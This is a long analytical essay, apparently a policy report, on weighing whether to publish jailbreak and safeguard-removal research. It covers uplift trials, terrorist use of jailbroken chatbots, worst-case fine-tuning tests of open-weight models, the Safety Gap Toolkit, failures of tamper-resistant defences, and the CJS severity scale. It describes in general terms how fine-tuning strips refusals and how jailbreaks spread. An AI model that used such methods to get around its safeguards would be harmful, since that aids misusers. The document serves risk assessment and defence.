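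The team was right to redact the list of routes, which was the most dangerous thing the study produced because it gathered scattered facts into a plan. Other developers had already published the uncensored model, and the team's only addition, about $20 of further training on virology papers, did not noticeably improve it. Without the list, however, outsiders cannot check the judgement that one participant came very close. Sharing logs on request reduces that problem, but only for readers the team trusts.

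### Trials with a control group

Later studies added the missing comparison. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 100-participant study of GPT-4 found at most a mild, non-significant improvement in accuracy.

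Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could draw on the models' knowledge. The study gave 57 people without much biology experience difficult questions and programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio.) Novices with AI did better than experts who used only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

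Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This figure may understate the difficulty misusers would face, because people don't always mention a difficulty, and a test question looks more innocent than a declared plan to kill people. But if a novice can get this kind of help without a jailbreak, publishing one changes little for that novice. A jailbreak adds more when the model refuses, as Llama 2 did when the hackathon participants announced their intentions.

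Answering questions is much easier than making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks, on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet. The other also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, so its access was roughly that of a misuser who has got past the filters.

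Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on completion. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have been slightly unhelpful or have more than doubled the success rate. However, participants with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked at a higher rate than those without it.

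The usual explanation for the disappointing result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' transcripts that frequent wrong advice from the mid-2025 models was another cause. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial was the best evidence that bypassing safeguards gave novices little practical help, but it probably understates H for current models.

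The largest of these studies suggests that H also varies by weapon. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write attack plans with or without an unreleased model. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions of existing ones. Only radiological plans met that standard, and biological plans improved the least. The standard is strict, so the model may still have helped with plans that did not meet it. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model stayed below the thresholds.

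None of these studies measures harm itself. A large gain in laboratory success might produce a smaller gain in attacks, since an attacker also needs a motive and materials. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. That is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it is a reason not to multiply H by whatever figure a trial reports.

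### Comparing a jailbreak with the next best option

Most of these trials compare an AI model with the internet. A researcher deciding whether to publish a jailbreak for a hosted model needs a different comparison, because a misuser without the jailbreak may still have an altered open-weight model. Let H₁ be the expected harm from a misuser with the jailbreak, and H₀ the expected harm from the same misuser with the altered model. If all misusers have the altered model, the added risk is

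(p₁ − p₀) × (H₁ − H₀)

The hypothetical universal jailbreak in the earlier table allows a harm of 1,000 and raises a misuser's chances by 0.60, so publishing it adds a risk of 600. If an altered open-weight model already allows a harm of 700, the added risk falls to 0.60 × 300 = 180. That is less than the benefit of 200, so the researcher could publish at once. If the altered model allows a harm of only 500, the added risk is 300 and the researcher should wait. The added risk equals the benefit when the altered model allows a harm of about 667, so the decision depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the hosted one in the dangerous subject.

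Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection compared it with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used one of the two models to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The sample was too small to support that conclusion, and comparing two models cannot by itself show that both are harmless. The design is still the right one for estimating what a new release, or a new jailbreak, adds to what people can already download.

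### Misuse on record

The most detailed account of terrorists using AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria. The former members said that both of the group's main factions had used AI for weapons support and tactical planning, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are hosted models with safeguards.

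The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISIS has offered training in jailbreaks since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders how to get past safety filters. ASIS International adds that ISIS supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that one former fighter told Juelich that foreign trainers gathered the leaders in a room and demonstrated the tools with a projector.

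It is not publicly known whether the trainers' methods came from published research. They could have read papers, worked by trial and error, or copied jailbreaks from social media, where many people who find jailbreaks post them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Boko Haram as a reason to fix how jailbreaks are reported, but do not say that research contributed. Interviews with former members cannot establish how much AI improved the group's attacks, because the group had other sources of expertise.

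Organised training can lower or raise the estimate. A group with trainers and paid accounts probably has working jailbreaks already, so another article about a familiar one adds little. But the group is also well placed to notice a new universal jailbreak and pass it on, so p₁ is high for any jailbreak it has not yet found. Leaving out technical details would protect less against a team of 20 than against a lone novice.

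Evidence about criminals is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks, again without saying where the jailbreaks came from. For altered models, 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications it found on GitHub (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. This count doesn't measure how many attacks anyone carried out with these programs. A single AI model also did the classification, without human validation.

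One family of altered models powers 30% of all these applications, malicious or not, largely because Ollama makes it easy to install. The people who built those applications did not need to read a paper or remove a safeguard, because someone else had already altered the models. Research may have helped the people who altered them, as it did with the one-command tool, but nobody has worked out how many of the malicious applications would exist without that research.

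Misusers may also be experts. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. The cases do not establish that a published jailbreak was involved, but they point to a gap in the evidence on H. The largest trials recruited novices, and a trained biologist is better able to recognise a model's mistakes and carry out its correct advice.

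## Estimating what publication adds for testing new models

Publishing work on safeguard removal can prevent harm if it leads a developer to test a model before release, find a danger and act on it. The chance of this, q in the decision rule, is roughly the product of three others:

q = a × f × r

Here a is the chance that publication leads a developer to run a test it would not otherwise run, f is the chance that the test then finds a serious danger, and r is the chance that the developer responds well enough to prevent the harm. With invented values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, q is 0.01. In the earlier example, another article on fine-tuning raised a misuser's chances by the same one percentage point, so publication would only break even.

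As models become more capable, *f* should rise, because there is more for a test to find. A little evidence about *r* comes from Amazon, which changed its model's training and filters after its trial of attack plans gave a bad result. The best evidence about *a* is what developers say they did before releasing open-weight models. The formula leaves out the benefit of a test that finds no danger, which can let a developer release a useful model with more confidence.

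### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers of earlier open-weight models had used the wrong test when they reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, because a determined attacker would alter the model first.

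The team therefore altered the larger gpt-oss model. One version no longer refused requests, and others also had extra training to make them as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The team assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. It used OpenAI's own training methods in the hope of finding the upper limit of what an attacker could achieve. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

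OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions for the test to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The team used OpenAI's hosted model o3 for comparison because the company had already judged it to be below High. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. For this, the team compared the model with the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

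| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
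| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

In biology the alterations raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference, because the original model had never refused the tasks and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

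OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and they say these results contributed to the decision to release. These conclusions apply to a model from 2025, and they expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

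OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same extra training as gpt-oss. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so the error does not weaken the case for release. The comparison with o3 left less room for error. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the test's methods, reported that o3 was close to the High threshold and already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test of errors in protocols, so the comparison depended heavily on whether OpenAI had drawn out everything gpt-oss could do on that test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that small training sets and simple tools might have led them to underestimate the model.

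They also warned against comparing a new model only with existing ones. Suppose each of ten releases scores three points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the last model scores 30 points above the starting point. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit on the score as well as a comparison.

The paper describes the alterations only in general terms, and OpenAI did not release the altered models. Wallace and colleagues judged that at this level of detail, the benefits of transparency outweighed the help it would give attackers. Another developer can copy the design of the test but would have to work out the training on its own.

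### What other developers have reported

Wallace and colleagues cite earlier public work on removing safeguards by fine-tuning as a reason for their test. This suggests that open discussion contributed to the test, although OpenAI's experts could have thought of it without reading those papers. The evidence that other developers adopted similar tests is weaker.

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. They found a report of tests on altered versions only for gpt-oss. They found no such report for the other nine, which included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, or for any of the image and video models in the survey. They caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them, and several of these models came out before OpenAI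 published its method.

The survey ends before the many large open-weight releases of 2026, and developers' disclosures about those vary. The AI company Thinking Machines released the full weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing. Its policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, promises "robust safety testing" and staged releases. Outsiders cannot tell from that phrase whether the testers remove a model's refusals before testing it. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

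OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI also tested how safely they behave as chatbots, because people can use an open-weight model in ways its developer did not intend. Before release, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 for the same reason that OpenAI asked its second question about gpt-oss.

The clearest sign of wider adoption comes from China. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine families without a reported test in 2025. In November 2026 the company and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and cites OpenAI's paper and the Safety Gap Toolkit. Under its rules, a developer should release the weights in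 full only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. A company that followed those rules would have to act on a bad result, which would raise r as well as a.

A framework is only a recommendation. Tse and colleagues report that in August 2026, Z.AI let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before widening access to it, and published the weights last. They do not say that anyone tested a version with its safeguards removed. Published methods have clearly influenced developers' recommendations, but the best evidence that they have changed a developer's practice is still gpt-oss.

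### The Safety Gap Toolkit

FAR.AI, a research organisation, published *The Safety Gap Toolkit* in July 2025, a month before gpt-oss came out. FAR.AI found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with safeguards removed. Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not report the methods or results.

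A direct test of what a model can do without its safeguards would put realistic dangerous questions to it and compare its replies with answers written by experts. The researchers knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could create a serious security risk. They measured two things separately instead and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a public multiple-choice test about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Models rarely refuse these questions because most are harmless. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to answer. The safety gap is the difference between accuracy multiplied by compliance before safeguard removal and the same product afterward.

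FAR.AI tested the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the biology tests on Llama-3, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from typically less than 5% to as much as 95%. The researchers concluded that the safeguards had mainly made the models refuse requests and had left their knowledge in place.

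Those figures show why the gap widens with size. Suppose that both the smallest and the largest model comply with 3% of requests before removal and 95% afterwards. The gap is then 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.03), or about 0.51, for the small model, and 0.85 × 0.92, or about 0.78, for the large one. The intact models would score about 0.02 and 0.03, so a test of them would barely distinguish the two. A developer that tests only the intact model can therefore miss most of the increase in risk that comes with a larger model.

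The measure exaggerates what weak models can do, because a model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions gets about 25% right. If it also complied with 95% of dangerous requests, it would score 0.24. The trend with size is more informative than any single score, although the researchers caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern.

As a side effect, fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. The other removal method hardly affected those answers. A developer that tried only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how useful an altered model would be to an attacker.

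FAR.AI said it released the code to save other researchers the work of building the same tests, make developers more accountable, and encourage work on safeguards that survive tampering. Open code also lets others add new ways of removing safeguards and new measures of danger. The release includes 1,111 dangerous requests for testing whether a model complies, but it leaves out answers to them, which the researchers considered an information hazard. Testers can also use the same code with their own confidential questions.

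Withholding the answers made the toolkit somewhat less accurate, because it cannot check whether a model's reply to a dangerous request is correct. Withholding them was still sensible, since correct answers would be useful to misusers who never ran the code. Releasing the code for removing safeguards was less clearly right, but it probably added little risk, since other people had already published both methods. The benefit depends on people using the toolkit to test new models, and there is little public evidence that developers do so.

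### Checking claims that safeguards are durable

A developer might not need to worry about the safety gap if its safeguards could survive tampering. In 2024 two research teams reported progress towards such safeguards. One trained a model that still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other tested its defence against 28 attacks and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the model.

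Both teams released their defended models. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on these models with small changes and found that the defences could become much less effective. For the first defence, they used the original team's code, data and settings, but let chance vary the result between runs. That change alone could make the defence fail, and the same was true of the second defence.

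An attack that works only some of the time is still a threat because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack on a defended model succeeds in one run out of five. A researcher who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the attack fail and may report that the defence works. An attacker who runs it ten times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues allowed that the defences might still make attacks harder, but they wanted developers to say exactly what a safeguard can resist, as the makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Casper and colleagues make a similar comparison across the field. Defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best withstand only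 several hundred steps. Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat.

Research in 2026 also found that defences built against fine-tuning often fail against other kinds of tampering. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such defences against well-known techniques that require fewer resources. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. The paper also presents an addition to the defences that lowered the success rates by 10–20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that tampering requiring few resources substantially increased harmful answers from three other models. It recommends that developers test several kinds of tampering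 before a release.

These studies are good evidence for the benefit of openness. The teams that built the defences had tested them, sometimes extensively, and still overestimated them. Other researchers could discover this because they had the defended models and often the code. The added risk was low, since the attacks were mostly familiar and the defended models were research prototypes. Without the corrections, a developer might have released a dangerous model believing that its refusals would last, or a government might have based a law on the same belief.

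Shared tests also have weaknesses. Qi and colleagues found that scores on the multiple-choice test that FAR.AI later used were sometimes unrelated to whether a model had lost its dangerous knowledge. A developer that relied on that test alone could wrongly conclude that hidden knowledge had been removed.

### Using the tests in a safety case

Developers also need a way to turn test results into a decision. One option is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a hypothetical hosted model.

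The developer starts with a version of the model that has no safeguards and estimates how likely a novice would be to cause large-scale harm with its help after a given amount of time. Paid testers then attack the protected version with a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long they need to get each one answered and adds time for obstacles such as banned accounts. The result shows how much of a misuser's time the safeguards would use up. The developer combines this with an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep trying, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

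Suppose 1,000 novices are each willing to spend ten weeks on an attack (all numbers in this example are invented). Without the model, one of them succeeds. With an unprotected model, ten do. If the model has safeguards that take six weeks to get past, only four weeks are left for the attack, and perhaps two novices succeed. The unprotected model therefore adds nine successful attacks, and the protected model adds one. Whether one additional successful attack is acceptable depends on the limit the developer has set.

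A newly published universal jailbreak could reduce the six weeks to almost nothing. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer therefore keeps testing after release, watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access before the risk passes the limit. A developer that follows this plan benefits from public reports of jailbreaks, though a private report would give it the same information sooner and without alerting misusers.

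This argument does not work for open-weight models. If removing the safeguards takes minutes, they barely delay an attacker, and the protected model is about as dangerous as the unprotected one. The developer then has to argue that the model would not be unacceptably dangerous even without safeguards, which is essentially how OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss. A durable safeguard would allow a different argument, but the developer would have to show how long it lasts, and research on defences suggests that the developer's own test is not enough evidence.

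### Whether developers could do this privately

One might object that none of this requires publication. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its own staff and training methods, and published only an outline. Other companies could run worst-case tests and act on the results without disclosing any of their methods, so the tests would give misusers no help.

Private testing with some outside review can be useful even without a public recipe. METR made 17 recommendations about the gpt-oss test, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. The important changes included adding training data aimed at the crucial test of errors in protocols, and rerunning the models on a corrected version of that test after OpenAI found that the old version overstated performance.

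But outsiders cannot check everything under such an arrangement. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version, because the company regards drafts as confidential. METR says the change did not affect its conclusions. METR could consider only suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and the review did not cover whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

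METR also asked what results would count as High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain why it chose them. Readers can therefore see how the altered gpt-oss scored, but not how close it came to a score that would have stopped the release. The published results are still useful outside OpenAI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses them as evidence of how closely open-weight models had approached closed ones in biology.

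Public methods can matter more to smaller developers, which may have neither the staff to design a worst-case test nor millions of dollars to spend on one. The Safety Gap Toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end processors, which a company that can train such a model can afford. The toolkit is less useful for the largest open-weight models, such as the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, unless someone extends the code.

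Publishing the code for a test does not ensure that developers will run it. The survey of 2025 models suggests that even large companies seldom reported such tests, and a small company rushing to release a model has little reason to look for problems. But public code weakens the excuse that testing is too difficult, and it gives regulators and customers a specific test to ask for. Outsiders can also run the test as soon as a model's weights are public, perhaps in time to influence the developer's next release.

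## Grading how serious a finding is

Tests of a model's safeguards can find anything from a harmless slip to a way of getting expert help with an attack. How much secrecy a finding needs depends largely on how serious it is. Under the decision rule, when a finding makes more harm possible, a smaller increase in a misuser's chances of success is enough for publication to do more harm than good.

Developers can also use severity to decide what to fix first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the AI industry had no agreed way to describe severity, so developers could not rank new jailbreaks and governments did not know when to act. The company wrote this after the US government restricted its model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, a scale for cybersecurity that it was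 developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### The four axes and five levels

The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, and ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
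| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability only | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

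Capability gain is high if a jailbreak's output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use, but whose output would impress an expert hacker, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because an attacker still needs hacking expertise to pick the few correct answers out of many wrong ones.

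The axes also separate a successful jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A "minor" jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually considers these narrow jailbreaks low to moderate in severity and is most concerned about universal ones.

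The grader adds up the four scores. Writing C for capability gain, R for breadth, W for ease of weaponization and D for discoverability,

total = C + R + W + D, provided that C is more than zero

If C is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is "informational", or CJS-0. Otherwise, a table of score ranges converts the total into CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

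The scores can be added, even though the added risk in the decision rule is a chance multiplied by a harm, because adding on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Suppose each extra point on any axis triples the expected harm (an invented figure). A jailbreak that scores one point more on two axes is then nine times as serious. Zero capability gain needs its own rule because it would make a product zero, but adding it leaves the other scores unchanged. Without that rule, a useless but famous jailbreak could get a fairly high total. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so differences in score don't correspond to exact ratios.

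### Working through an example

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a model write expert-level attack code with severe consequences, but only for a single vulnerability. She tells the developer and nobody else. The capability gain is 4, the highest score on that axis. Breadth is 0, because the technique works on one vulnerability, and discoverability is 0, because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The total is

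4 + 0 + W + 0 = 4 + W

where W is small if she needed days of skilled prompting and larger if the first attempt worked.

The developer may raise the level that corresponds to this total but may not lower it, even if it considers the rubric too harsh in a particular case. One reason to raise it would be that the vulnerability is new, critical, hard to discover and present in widely used software, since output like that can justify an urgent response even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic gives two other reasons: nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or it becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings.

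Anthropic gives examples for both ends of the scale. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a publicly shared prompt that works across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields only a tutorial-level version of SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases, is rated CJS-0. Because textbooks teach the same thing, the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't count.

### Why the same behaviour can get a lower grade later

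How much capability a finding adds depends on what else is available, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that let attackers run almost any code on affected systems. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

In Anthropic's thought experiment, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. The jailbreak is severe in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool or model can find the flaw. The same jailbreak with the same result today is graded CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and so the capability gain is zero.

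Log4Shell scores 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, which measures how bad a flaw is for a system that still has it. The CJS level describes what a jailbreak adds for an attacker, so it is much closer to the added risk that matters for publication. Capability gain corresponds to H₁ − H₀ in the earlier formula for a jailbreak with substitutes.

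A grade can go out of date during an embargo. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become common in defensive work. If a researcher agrees to wait three months and an open-weight model as capable as the one studied appears after one month, much of the reason for waiting is gone. It makes sense to regrade the finding shortly before publication and whenever a strong new model comes out.

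With a moving baseline, grades can also stay low while attackers' abilities grow. Wallace and colleagues saw the same danger in comparing a new model only with existing ones. Anthropic has a reasonable answer for finding vulnerabilities. It wants Fable 5 to do this when other widely available models can too, because defenders need to find and fix those flaws. The answer is weaker for ransomware, because writing it does little to help defenders. Fable 5's filters are meant to block ransomware no matter how many other models will write it, yet a jailbreak that produced only ordinary ransomware could still be graded CJS-0.

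### How publication changes the grade

In the worked example, the total was 4 + W while the researcher kept the technique to herself. If she posts it online, discoverability goes from zero to its full score, so the total rises even though the model hasn't changed. Ease of weaponization can also rise if she includes a ready-made tool, because her readers then need less skill with language models.

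A developer can therefore use the CJS level to decide how urgently to act, but the level alone is a poor guide to how much a researcher should keep secret. A universal jailbreak that thousands of people are already sharing may be CJS-4. The developer should fix it at once, but a researcher who discusses it adds little risk, since its discoverability score cannot go any higher. A jailbreak that is still confidential can have a lower level but need more secrecy, because publishing it would raise the level.

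A researcher can deal with this by grading a finding twice, once with its current discoverability score and once with the maximum score. The second grade shows how serious the finding would be if it were public, and the difference between the two shows how much of that seriousness would come from publishing it. The researcher still has to use judgement, because "already public" covers both a prompt in an obscure forum and one in a newspaper, and moving a prompt from the forum to the newspaper would expose it to many more people.

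A fix can also change how serious a finding is. Anthropic says an improved filter blocks the technique behind the June report on Fable 5 in more than 99% of cases. Publishing a technique that is blocked so reliably would still raise its discoverability, but an attacker would gain very little from it, at least on that model.

The same exercise is useful for safeguard removal, although Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks. Fine-tuning away an open-weight model's refusals scores high on breadth, because it unlocks almost everything the model can do. It is also easy to turn into an attack, thanks to one-command tools and ready-made altered copies, and it is already fully public. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, meaning how far the model exceeds what people can already use. For a very capable new model the result could be CJS-4, and the lack of any fix would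 be a further reason to raise a lower grade. Because the technique is already public, discussing it doesn't change the discoverability score, but releasing the weights of a more capable model changes the capability score a great deal.

The draft's treatment of confidential reports is weak. A jailbreak can score zero on discoverability either because finding it takes months of specialist work or because the person who found it has kept it confidential. Confidentiality doesn't stop someone else from finding the same technique, so a developer that persuades a reporter to keep quiet can lower the grade without making its model any safer. Anthropic does give the maximum discoverability score to any jailbreak so easy to find that it is effectively public, but someone still has to judge how easy it is to find.

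Outside tests can help with that judgement. FAR.AI, which made the Safety Gap Toolkit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300 in July 2026, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If a jailbreak costs only a few hundred dollars to find, one reporter's discretion offers little protection, and a discoverability score of zero would be hard to defend.

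### Other scales, and what CVSS got wrong

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes Anthropic's criteria as a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes organisations made with CVSS. For years many of them, including the US government, set deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by CVSS score. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to attack, and the article cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that considers such circumstances.

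Resilient Cyber identifies the same gap in the CJS criteria. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that controls a company's production systems, even if the technique is the same. This is right when an attacker hijacks someone else's model, but it matters less for the misuse that the CJS scale mainly addresses, where attackers have their own accounts and use the model's output against targets of their choice.

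The newsletter proposes that an independent organisation maintain the scale, and suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of the security foundation OWASP, as the best place for it. AIVSS had reached version 0.8 and covers many other problems, such as poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and admits to bias. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as government agencies, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not eliminate it.

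The security group 0DIN has a 0-to-10 scale specifically for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents it as a way to rank techniques by their effectiveness across models, topics and scenarios. One of its three dimensions, "blast radius", is how widely a technique works across models. A researcher deciding how many developers to notify would want to know this, and CJS doesn't measure it because its breadth axis counts tasks and targets. But the 0DIN score doesn't account for what attackers could already do. It would not fall as public tools improve, so it is a better measure of how well a jailbreak works than of how much harm publishing it would add.

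In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. If all the members used the same scale, their grades would at least be comparable.

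### Developers as judges of their own models

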